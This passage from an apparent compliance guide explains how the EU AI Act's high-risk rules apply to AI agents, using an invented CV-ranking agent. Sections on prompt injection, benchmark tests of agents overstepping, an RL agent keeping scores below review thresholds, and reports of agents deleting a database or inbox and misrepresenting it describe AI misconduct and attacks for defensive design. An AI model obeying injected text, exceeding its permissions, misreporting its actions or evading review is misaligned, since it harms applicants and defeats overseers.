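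Now suppose the company credibly excludes the Annex III uses. It tells customers on its website and in its instructions, contracts and sales presentations that they must not use Agent B to evaluate job applicants, employees, students or borrowers, and it rules out the other Annex III uses just as specifically. Its advertisements never show Agent B shortlisting applicants, and it provides no template for comparing CVs. Its sales staff turn away customers who want a recruitment tool, which matters because a provider's statements count as well as its documents. Agent B is then not high-risk, even though the software is the same.

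A court might not accept the Commission's approach in full. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use "specified" in the provider's materials, and a company that never mentions hiring has not specified it. The Commission also seems to blur its own distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse by giving weight to what a provider could foresee. The Commission's position is strongest when a company advertises an agent for "any task", which includes hiring, and weaker when the company describes several harmless uses and doesn't mention others.

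### Whether exclusions are a way out

A provider that repeats the exclusion in all its materials can avoid the high-risk class, even if it suspects that many customers will ignore the exclusion. The Commission asks for clear, concrete and coherent limits, but does not ask providers to block the excluded uses or watch for them.

Excluding these uses has a commercial cost, which limits abuse to some extent. Agent B's company could not advertise the agent to HR departments, banks or universities for the tasks they may want most. The cost is smaller if those customers buy the agent for office work anyway and then quietly use it to rank applicants. The company then receives the same subscription fee, and the provider's duties pass to the customer.

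A careful provider can therefore avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses. The Commission could make such exclusions harder to abuse in the final guidelines by treating a provider's response to known use as evidence of its purpose. If Agent B's company can see that thousands of customers upload CVs every day and it builds a faster CV reader, the exclusion is no longer believable. It is much more convincing if the company makes the agent refuse to rank applicants. The law doesn't clearly require such a refusal, but it would be the company's best evidence in a dispute.

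### Common types of agent

Nannini and colleagues sort agents by the kind of work organisations give them. The table shows how the Act and the Commission's draft apply to five of these types.

| Type of agent | Normally not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers questions about orders and refunds | Infers customers' emotions from their voices |
| Coding | Writes, tests and corrects software | Also scores developers' performance for their manager |
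| Credit | Helps a customer fill in a loan application | Judges whether a person can repay a mortgage |
| Clinical | Books appointments | Recommends treatment, if medical device law requires an outside assessment |
| Infrastructure | Predicts the load on a network | Controls the fire alarms in a critical data centre |

Small differences in what an agent does can change its risk class. In customer service, detecting anger from a caller's voice makes an agent high-risk, but detecting it from the wording of an email does not, because Annex III covers emotion recognition only when it uses biometric data.

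Whether a credit agent is high-risk depends on who is borrowing and what for. The European Commission includes mortgages and ordinary consumer credit in the high-risk class, but leaves out travel loans and premium credit cards because it does not consider them essential. Judging a company's finances is not a listed use, and neither is detecting fraud if that is the system's main purpose. An agent that handles both essential and non-essential loans is high-risk.

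In the European Commission's view, an agent is high-risk under the infrastructure category only if a member state has officially identified the organisation using it as critical. That status can be confidential, so the agent's provider may be unable to check it. The Commission suggests that a critical organisation can ask for a compliant product without explaining why, but this relies on the organisation knowing the rule and remembering to ask.

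A product's name is therefore a poor guide to its risk class. Nannini and colleagues recommend listing the agent's actions, the data it uses and the people it affects. A provider would do better to start from that list and compare each entry with Annex III.

### Powerful agents without a listed use

The main objection to a test based on purpose is that it largely leaves out how much an agent can do. Annex III mostly covers judgements about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a visa, but agents can also cause harm through their actions. Suppose an IT company gives Agent B administrator access to a client's servers, and the agent deletes the client's order records while trying to free up disk space. Managing servers for an ordinary business isn't a listed use, so the high-risk rules would not require anyone to test the agent for such mistakes, keep logs or make sure a person could stop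 it.

The rules on infrastructure support this objection. The European Commission counts only physical harm to people or property, so an agent that optimises a large cloud company's network is not high-risk, even though a mistake could take thousands of businesses offline for a day and cause enormous losses. Yet the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a translation tool that helps transport staff talk to drivers.

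The Act's rules for general-purpose models partly cover powerful agents, because the duties on systemic risk apply whatever use a company sells its agent for. Regulating the model makes sense for the most extreme risks, because many agents share the same model.

The reply is much less convincing for ordinary damage. One client's lost records are not a systemic risk, so a model provider could meet all its duties without considering them. The duties may also fall on the wrong company. If a small firm builds a server agent on another company's model, the model's maker must assess the model without knowing which servers the agent can reach. The small firm knows this but has no comparable duty. If the model poses no systemic risk, its maker has only the basic duties, which don't include assessing such dangers.

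The Commission can add uses to Annex III and must review the list every year. But Article 7 allows additions only within the eight existing areas, and none of them covers general access to a company's computers or bank account.

A test based on capability would also have serious problems. Many agents run on the same few powerful models, so such a test could impose the full high-risk duties on an agent that only books meeting rooms. Providers also know what they are selling an agent for before they release it, but may discover some of its abilities only later. The test based on purpose works well for Agent A, whose risks come directly from the job it does.

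A rule based on an agent's access would be a better addition. Whatever the agent's purpose, lawmakers could require basic testing, logs and a way to stop it if a provider sells it with the ability to delete business records or make payments without approval. Contract and liability law may compensate the client for lost records, but they don't require anyone to test the agent first.

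## Designing a high-risk agent: risk management, data, logs, accuracy and security

Agent A is high-risk because it ranks job applicants. If its firm first sells the agent in January 2028, the firm must build it to meet Articles 8 to 15 and organise its own work in line with Article 17. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, mostly sets goals without giving numbers. For example, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 an "acceptable" level of remaining risk. The firm must choose its own figures in light of the agent's intended purpose and the state of the art, and be ready to defend them to an authority.

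### Listing the agent's actions and limiting them

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the agent's life. The provider first identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that it can reasonably foresee when customers use the agent as intended. It then estimates the seriousness of these risks and of those from foreseeable misuse, and adds any risks it discovers after release.

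The provider must first remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and finally inform or train its customers. A warning in the manual is not enough if the provider could have removed the risk through design. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, so the provider is not responsible for an employer's decision to offer low pay.

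A program that only scores CVs can fail by giving a wrong score, but an agent can also take a wrong action, and it chooses the order of its steps as it goes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, gives the examples of an agent that deletes files still in use because their names match "old" and another that gets stuck in a loop and makes 10,000 unintended calls to other software.

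Nobody can list every possible sequence of steps. But an agent can act only through its tools, so the firm can list every single action, as Nannini and colleagues recommend. For Agent A, the list might begin like this:

| Action | Possible harm | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a CV | It misses a foreign degree | Unreadable pages go to a recruiter | CVs in many formats and languages |
| Rank applicants | It puts women or older people at a disadvantage | Scores use only the criteria in the job description | Pairs of CVs that differ in one personal detail |
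| Book an interview | It shows applicants the recruiter's private appointments | It sees only free and busy times | Full and conflicting calendars |
| Send an email | It rejects people without approval | The mail software holds each rejection until a recruiter releases it | Attempts to send without approval |
| Keep notes | It uses one applicant's health details when judging another | It deletes its notes after each application | Two applications in a row |

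If employers may use Agent A to hire apprentices, the firm must also consider its effect on people under 18.

Before release, the provider has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. Agent A's firm might decide that the agent may lose a qualification from at most 1 in 200 CVs, and that it must never send a rejection without approval. Testing can't prove that the agent meets the second requirement, and a block in the mail software would be much stronger evidence than a clean test. If 1,000 independent test runs produce no unauthorised rejection, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 150 wrongful emails a year with 50,000 applicants.

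People usually discover a gap in the list when the agent does something unexpected. For instance, a customer might find that Agent A has cancelled a recruiter's medical appointment to make room for an interview. The firm should then add the action to the list and check which other calendar entries the agent can change.

### Data when another company trained the model

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must know where the data came from, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. These duties are written for a provider that has the data. Agent A's firm bought its model from a supplier and will probably never see the text used to train it.

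The firm might try to rely on Article 10(6). Under this paragraph, only the rules on testing data apply if a provider develops a system without "techniques involving the training of AI models". The firm could say that it trained nothing itself. This argument is risky, because the system contains a model that somebody trained, and the paragraph does not clearly distinguish between the firm's training and its supplier's. A cautious firm would assume that the full article applies and show what it can:

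- what the supplier discloses, under their written agreement, about the sources of the training data, its languages and its known weaknesses;
- full records for any data that the firm itself added, such as old hiring decisions it used to train the model further;
- a test set that resembles the applicants its customers will actually get.

The test set matters most because it measures the finished agent. Suppose the firm writes 500 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a foreign-sounding name. If the agent scores the CV with that name lower in 300 pairs, higher in 100 and the same in the other 100, the firm has found a bias that it must deal with, even if the supplier's description of its training data looks good. The test set should also reflect local conditions, so a firm that sells to Portuguese hotels and Finnish shipyards can't rely on tests with the CVs of German office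 workers.

To check for some biases, the firm needs sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities, that data protection law normally stops it from using. The new Article 4a, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows the firm to use such data in exceptional cases if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The firm must secure the sensitive data, restrict access to it, record why it was needed and delete it after correcting the bias. Lawmakers intended the permission to apply before the high-risk rules do, so that firms can prepare.

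One condition is that other parties must not receive or access the sensitive data. This is hard to meet for the many agents that send everything they process to a model on the supplier's servers. Agent A's firm could keep the list of applicants' ethnic origins on its own computers, send only the CVs to the model, and compare the scores with the list afterwards. Even this may not be enough, because a CV can suggest an applicant's religion, for example by mentioning voluntary work for a church.

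Data problems can also start after release. If Agent A stores which applicants recruiters liked and favours similar ones next time, each round of hiring reinforces the preferences of the last. When a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its provider to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. The warning sign is a shortlist that becomes more uniform each month while the applicant pool stays the same.

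### How small errors add up

Under Article 15, the agent must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state that level, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

An agent's accuracy on a single step is a poor guide to its accuracy over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of completing 50 steps without a mistake.

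| Accuracy per step | 10 steps without error | 50 steps without error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% |

To complete 99% of its 50-step tasks without error, an agent can make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

This calculation can be too pessimistic, because many mistakes are harmless and an agent may notice and correct others. If a check after each step catches four errors in five, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a clean 50-step run rises from 61% to about 90%. Adding checks can help as much as buying a better model. Giving the agent fewer steps also helps, for example by letting ordinary software copy dates into a table.

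The calculation can also hide errors that are concentrated in one group. Suppose Agent A takes five steps for each of 400 applicants and gets 99% of the steps right. About 20 applicants will have an error in their file, and the firm could advertise an accuracy of 95% per applicant. But errors are rarely spread evenly. If all 20 affected applicants are among the 40 with foreign degrees, the agent makes errors on half of that group. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the agent's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", which it nearly always is for a recruitment tool.

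Consistency needs a separate test, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The firm can run the same 400 applications 20 times and count how often each person makes the top ten. If somebody comes third in one run and sixtieth in the next, the ranking is partly random, even if its average quality is good. The firm could then average several runs, or show recruiters an unranked group of similarly strong applicants.

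### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to withstand outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance, including attacks on training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. For agents, the most important attack is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that the agent will read. Agent A constantly reads documents from strangers, any of which could contain such instructions.

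Syed and colleagues explain that current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. One test they report, by Zhan and colleagues, tried 1,054 cases on 30 agents with access to tools. An agent running on GPT-4, a now dated model, followed the planted instructions in roughly a quarter of cases. Newer models may do better, but a provider can't assume that any model will always refuse such instructions.

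The firm could instruct the model to email only the applicant whose CV it is reading. The model will usually follow this instruction, but other text may override it. An instruction can also fail without an attacker. According to *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a security researcher at Meta reported that an agent began deleting her inbox although she had told it to wait for approval.

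Nannini and colleagues therefore argue that providers should enforce an agent's permissions outside the model. The model only proposes an action, and ordinary software checks the proposal against a fixed list of permissions before carrying it out or refusing. If hidden text causes Agent A to try to send all the CVs to an unknown address, the mail software rejects the address, whatever the text says.

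This protects against forbidden actions but not against bad judgement in a permitted one. Agent A has permission to score applicants, so nothing would block it if hidden text in a CV led it to give 95 points instead of 60. To reduce this risk, the firm could have a component without access to tools turn each CV into a plain table of jobs, dates and qualifications, and score only the table. It could also alert the recruiter to any text in a CV that a human reader can't see.

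A rise in refused actions is a useful early sign of an attack. A successful attack on the score is harder to notice, so the firm should regularly compare a sample of high scores with a recruiter's own opinion of those CVs.

Some providers can meet the security requirements of Article 15 through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. If a high-risk system falls under that law and meets its essential requirements, the AI Act treats the system as secure to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers Article 15's security requirements. The first European standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act does not satisfy Article 15's accuracy requirements, and the law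 may not cover an agent that exists only as an online service.

### How often agents overstep in tests

*Boiling the Frog*, by Nannini, Smith and others, is a benchmark for agents that do office work. It tested nine models in 157 scenarios, each with a folder of files that the agent could list, read and change. A simulated employee began with harmless requests and later asked for something risky. The researchers counted a failure only if the agent changed a file into a state defined in advance as unsafe, regardless of what the agent said.

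The agents failed in 44.4% of 1,403 scored results. The failure rate ranged from 20.5% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In the scenarios about loss of human control, the rate averaged 93.3%, and no model was below 70%. The models refused harmless work in only five of 1,020 comparison results, so the better scores did not come from refusing everything.

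The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the 44% figure does not show how often ordinary office tasks go wrong. Some of the models are small and cheap, and newer ones have appeared since the test in May 2026. But a small firm may well choose a cheap model to process thousands of CVs, and the fourfold difference between models suggests that this choice affects safety as well as cost.

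The software around the model also affected the results. When Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 inside the coding tool Codex, its failure rate was 3.8%, but it also did less of the harmless work. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed slightly more often inside Claude Code (24.4%) than in the researchers' own basic setup. Agent A's firm therefore can't simply copy its supplier's safety results into its own documentation. It has to test the finished agent. Because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect safety score, the firm should report how much useful work the agent does alongside how often it oversteps.

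Agent A could realistically face a problem like the one in these scenarios. A hurried recruiter might ask it to tidy the rejection template, then to shorten the approval form, and finally to remove the approval step. Each request seems like a small step from the last. The firm can prevent the agent from removing the approval step by storing the approval rule where the agent has no permission to change it.

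### A log for one rejected applicant

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log should help people spot dangerous situations and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer follow how the system is working. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, so Agent A's firm has to decide what to record.

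A list of inputs and outputs can serve as the log for a program that takes one input and gives one output, but it is of little use for an agent, because a mistake in the second step may have no consequences until the ninth. Each entry needs the application number and the number of the step that led to it, so that somebody can trace a mistake back to its source. The log should also show which version of the model, instructions and settings the agent was using.

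Here is how a log might look for an invented applicant, number 217, whom an employer rejects on 3 March 2028:

| Time | Event | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Agent opens the application | Vacancy, copy of the CV, versions of the agent and model |
| 09:00:05 | Agent calls the CV reader | Extracted text, with a warning that page 2 is unreadable |
| 09:00:09 | Agent fills in the table | Three jobs, no degree |
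| 09:00:14 | Agent scores the applicant | 54 out of 100, with 0 out of 25 for education |
| 09:41:30 | Agent ranks all applicants | Place 212 of 400 |
| 09:41:33 | Agent asks to send a rejection | Draft email, request on hold for approval |
| 14:31:10 | Recruiter approves | Her user number, and that she did not open the CV |
| 14:31:11 | Mail software sends the email | Recipient and final text |

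If the applicant complains, the firm can use the log to find the cause in a few minutes. The degree was on page 2, the document reader could not process that page, and the agent treated the missing information as a missing qualification. The firm can also see from the log that the recruiter approved the rejection without looking at the CV, so she could not have noticed the error. With only the final score, the firm might have concluded that the applicant was less qualified.

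The software around the model should write the log, not the model. Syed and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Bisconti and colleagues report that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and companies, and then misrepresented some of what it had done. The firm can also store Agent A's explanations, but it should label them as the agent's own account.

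Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. If Agent A runs on its firm's servers, the firm could delete applicant 217's entries as early as 3 September 2028. That may be too soon for recruitment, because a rejected applicant might take longer to suspect discrimination and find a lawyer. But the log contains a lot of personal data, and data protection law does not let the firm keep it indefinitely just in case. The firm could keep the whole log for a fixed period that it can justify, and after that keep only statistics without names.

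A firm can test its logging before release by giving the log of a rejected application to an employee who did not build the agent and asking why the applicant was rejected. If the employee has to guess, the log is missing information.

### Instructions, documentation and quality management

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions they can understand and use. These must cover the system's accuracy, intended purpose and known risks, the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs. For an agent, the provider should also list the actions it can take and the systems it can reach, because a recruiter can't supervise actions she doesn't know the agent can take. A specific warning, such as "Agent A may misread scanned CVs. Check every application with a page warning", is more useful than a general statement that AI can make mistakes.

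The technical documentation under Article 11 is mainly for authorities and any outside checking body involved. The provider must write it before release and keep it up to date, which takes discipline when the model, instructions and tools can all change separately. Small and medium-sized enterprises, including Agent A's firm with its 60 staff, may use a simplified form that the Commission has to create. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized definition.

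Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 17*, this consists of written policies, procedures and instructions, starting with a strategy for complying with the Act. In practice, these should specify who may approve a new tool for the agent, who tests a new model and who can stop a release. A smaller company can have a simpler system, but the Omnibus makes clear that the agent must still meet the same level of protection. In a firm of 60 people, a few pages and a named person for each task may be enough.

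Weak quality management often goes unnoticed until something else goes wrong. If an employer reports strange rankings and nobody at the firm can say which version was running that day or who approved it, the firm has a problem under Article 17 as well as Article 15.

### The European standards and where they stand

In early December 2026, most of the harmonised standards for these duties were still drafts, which carry the letters "prEN" instead of "EN".

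| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Finished, with a reference in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | In development |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | In development, in several parts |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
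| prEN 18284 | Quality of data sets (Article 10) | Working draft in January 2026 |

Most of these stages come from a list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site on standards. The list is undated but already includes the finished EN 18286. It gives logging, transparency and human oversight separate parts of prEN 18229. In January, Nannini and colleagues still listed all three in the first part, with accuracy and robustness in the second, so companies should check the numbering before they buy a draft.

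EN 18286 took almost a year to pass through the last stages. National standards bodies could comment and vote on the draft from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. The Commission announced the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Following a standard gives a presumption of conformity only after its reference is published there. Before that, the Commission checks that the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

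The process took almost a year from the start of the public enquiry. If a draft entered its enquiry in early December 2026 and took as long, it would get its reference in November 2027, a few weeks before Agent A's firm has to comply. The firm can't wait that long to design its logs and permissions.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a draft standard if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, so the first version could contain faults that experts have already pointed out. This is a real danger for agents because, according to Nannini and colleagues, two detailed lists of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafters of the cybersecurity standard to use.

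No standard in the series is specifically about agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, and the cybersecurity draft treats open-ended code execution as a risk. They expect the cybersecurity draft to also address where a provider should enforce permissions. But most of the drafts are confidential, so they partly infer the content from what the Act requires. The Future Society concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

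Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement while the drafts are secret. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). More openness would especially help small providers, which can rarely afford to send experts to the drafting meetings.

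Agent A's firm can already use EN 18286 to organise its work. Smith explains that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the whole Act, so the firm's procedures should cover everything from data to security. The firm still needs its own test results to show that the agent ranks applicants accurately and resists hidden instructions, because following the standard does not establish either.

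## Human oversight and the duties of the deployer

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk agent to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is working, and Article 26 requires the deployer to supply those people. Both articles apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, unless the system is still exempt because of its age.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a recruiter who oversees Agent A, they would mean roughly this:

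- She understands what the agent can and can't do, and can monitor it well enough to spot odd behaviour. She has to know, for instance, that it misreads scanned CVs.
- She stays aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- She interprets the output correctly. A score of 54 out of 100 is not a 54% chance that the applicant would do the job well.
- She can ignore, override or reverse the output, for example by moving the applicant in place 212 onto the shortlist.
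- She can interrupt the agent with a stop button or something similar, which must bring it to a halt "in a safe state".

The Act requires the provider only to help the recruiter remain aware of automation bias, and that awareness may not stop her from following a bad ranking.

The safe state matters more for an agent than for a program that only gives scores. Suppose the recruiter presses stop while Agent A is moving an interview, after it has cancelled the old appointment but before it has booked the new one. The applicant now has no interview. The firm should make the agent finish or undo a half-done action before it halts, and show the recruiter which applicants it had already dealt with.

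The provider can build oversight measures into the agent, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, Agent A's firm could program the hold on rejections and instruct employers to have a second recruiter check some decisions. Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Until the European standard on oversight is ready, firms can consult a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

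### Why agents are hard to oversee

Syed and colleagues define an agent partly by sparse oversight, meaning that people check on it far less often than it acts. A mistake or an attack can therefore continue through many steps before anyone checks. They also point out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse.

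Suppose Agent A takes six actions and 15 seconds to process each application. It will get through 1,000 applications in a little over four hours. A recruiter who checks once an hour will find about 1,400 new actions each time, and the early mistakes will no longer look like mistakes. For example, if the agent failed to read the page with an applicant's degree, she will see a neat table that lists no degree for that applicant.

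Training can make this worse. Nannini and colleagues warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may evade oversight. An agent rewarded for filling vacancies quickly might learn to keep its scores just outside the range that sends a file to a recruiter. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are getting harder to monitor, a concern the Commission had already raised with OpenAI and Anthropic.

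### Three ways to oversee 1,000 applications

In this example, an employer receives 1,000 applications, invites 50 people and rejects 950. For each application, Agent A opens the file, reads the CV, fills in a table, gives a score, places the applicant in the ranking and sends an email. Checking a single action takes 30 seconds on average, and checking a decision with the CV open takes two minutes. These times are invented, so an employer should replace them with its own.

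| Arrangement | Reviewer time | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 6,000 checks, 50 hours | A mistake in one step, before it spreads | Unfair patterns across applicants, and whatever a tired reviewer waves through |
| Approve only invitations and rejections | 1,000 checks, about 33 hours | A wrong decision about one person, if the reviewer reads the CV | Unfair patterns, and harm from steps that nobody thought were important |
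| Monitor, with a stop control | 1 hour of alerts and 100 sampled files, a little over 4 hours | Loops, sudden changes and some unfair patterns | Most individual errors, and emails that have already gone out |

Requiring a person to approve every action is probably the worst choice for Agent A. A recruiter could read all 1,000 CVs herself in 50 hours at three minutes each, so the employer would save nothing. Nearly all of the 6,000 approval requests would be harmless, and she would soon approve them without reading. Syed and colleagues name approval fatigue and automation bias as the typical problems of agents that wait for human approval.

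Approving only the consequential actions saves her time for them, but this works only if the firm has correctly identified which actions are consequential. If it treats calendar changes as harmless, for example, the agent can cancel appointments without anyone checking.

The bigger danger is that the recruiter will rush. At five seconds per decision, she could approve all 1,000 in under an hour and a half, and a busy employer may plan for that. The firm can make this harder by keeping the approve button inactive until she has opened the CV. It could also add a few test files with known errors and count how many she finds, which would help the employer measure how well its oversight works.

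Monitoring takes little time because most files go unread. If the agent has made a serious error about 20 of the 1,000 applicants, a random sample of 100 files will include two of theirs on average, with a 12% chance of including none. The recruiter may also use the stop control too late. At one email a second, the agent sends 950 rejections in about 16 minutes, so if she reacts after five minutes, 300 have already gone out. Holding all emails for a day would give her time to use the control.

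Monitoring alone also raises a problem under data protection law. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among the rules that apply to a recruitment agent. That article restricts fully automated decisions that have significant effects, and an automatic rejection may well be one.

For Agent A, the best choice is for the employer to approve invitations and rejections and regularly check the results by group. Article 4a, in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets deployers use sensitive data for this check on the same strict conditions as providers. If the check takes an hour, the employer would spend about 34 hours on oversight, roughly a third less than reading everything by hand. Most buyers of a recruitment agent will be hoping to save much more time than that.

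### Whether reviewers catch the errors

These estimates depend on recruiters recognising a bad decision when they look at it. Two recent experiments on hiring suggest they may not, at least when the problem is bias.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) had 528 people choose between candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. The candidates' names and affiliations suggested their race, and the researchers controlled the quality of the CVs. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people chose candidates of each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people also favoured that group, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the AI even though they thought its recommendations were poor.

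The second experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers highlight a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

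Both experiments used single recommendations, so they don't show how well people oversee an agent that takes thousands of steps. They also concern bias, which is hard to see in one file. A recruiter reading a CV may be much better at noticing a missing degree. But the results suggest that firms shouldn't rely on recruiters to correct a skewed ranking. The firm has to find the skew in its own tests, and the employer has to look for it in the results across all candidates.

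A speaker in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that opaque models add to the difficulty, because reviewers can't always tell how a model reached its result. One easy precaution is to have the recruiter form her own view of a CV before the screen shows her the agent's score.

### Whether a highly autonomous agent can comply

Experts disagree about whether Article 14 can work for an agent that runs for hours on its own. According to Nannini and colleagues, an October 2025 brief by ACM's European policy committee on the systemic risks of agents raised concerns about whether existing oversight mechanisms are adequate. Nannini and colleagues themselves conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

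Such drift would prevent the human oversight that Article 14 requires. If Agent A adjusts its scoring every week without recording the changes, by June the instructions will no longer describe how it works. The recruiter can't spot unusual behaviour because neither she nor the firm knows what is usual.

The opposing argument relies on Article 14(3), which requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Lawmakers clearly expected some high-risk systems to be quite autonomous and did not require a person to approve each action. On this view, a competent person with good alerts and a working stop control can provide enough oversight.

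This argument is right about individual approvals, but "commensurate" also means that a more autonomous agent needs stronger measures. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight while the system is in use, so reading the logs a week later is not enough. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Nannini and colleagues object to untraceable drift, and a provider can avoid much of that by keeping the agent on a fixed version and recording every change.

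A sensible test is whether the overseer could notice a problem and stop the agent before the harm becomes hard to undo. Agent A can pass if its mail software holds rejections until a recruiter has looked at them, but would fail if it sent each one within a second of scoring the CV, however good the recruiter's dashboard was. Agent B is far more autonomous, yet Article 14 doesn't apply to it if its company has credibly excluded the high-risk uses.

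### The deployer's duties in order

The duties on the European Commission's *Article 26* page follow the course of a deployment fairly closely. An employer using Agent A would have to do the following:

1. Follow the instructions for use. If they tell recruiters to check every application with a page warning, the employer needs a procedure that makes this happen. An employer that departs far enough from the agent's intended use may even become its provider.
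2. Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs her manager's permission to reverse a rejection lacks the authority. One who gets a single afternoon for 33 hours of checking lacks the support.
3. Make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the employer controls it. Applicants write their own CVs, but the employer writes the job description. If an old description still demands a driving licence for a desk job, the agent will mark people down for no good reason.
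4. Monitor the agent and pass relevant information to its provider. If the employer has reason to think that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must stop using the agent and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules.
5. Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months, as the provider must. If the logs are on the firm's servers, the employer should arrange access in the contract.
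6. Tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the agent in the workplace. This clearly covers employees who apply for another job in the company. It would be wise to tell the recruiters too, because the log records whether they opened each CV.
7. Tell applicants that the employer is using a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about them.

The notice to applicants is separate from the Article 50 notice, which is for people who deal directly with an AI. If Agent A only ranks CVs and a recruiter writes all the emails, applicants never deal with the agent, but the employer must still tell them about the ranking.

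Some deployers have further duties. Public authorities must check that the system is in the EU database and may not use it if it isn't. Police forces that search recorded footage for a suspect's face generally need authorisation from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Every deployer must cooperate with the authorities and, where data protection law requires an impact assessment, use the provider's instructions to prepare it.

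Much of this is open to interpretation, such as how much training is enough. The Omnibus did not change Article 26, but the Commission must now issue guidelines on it, with no fixed deadline. Deployers may therefore have to write their procedures before the guidelines come out.

### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists three main conditions for this right. The deployer must have based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The person must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would normally meet all three conditions.

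The employer must then clearly explain what part the AI played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If the agent failed to read an applicant's degree, for example, a proper answer would be that Agent A scored the application and gave no points for education because it could not read page 2, and that a recruiter approved the rejection without opening the CV. It would not be enough to answer, "Our system found other candidates more suitable."

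The employer's letter tells the applicant exactly what to challenge. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must allow people to contest AI decisions effectively. The employer should base its explanation on the log, not on the agent's own account.

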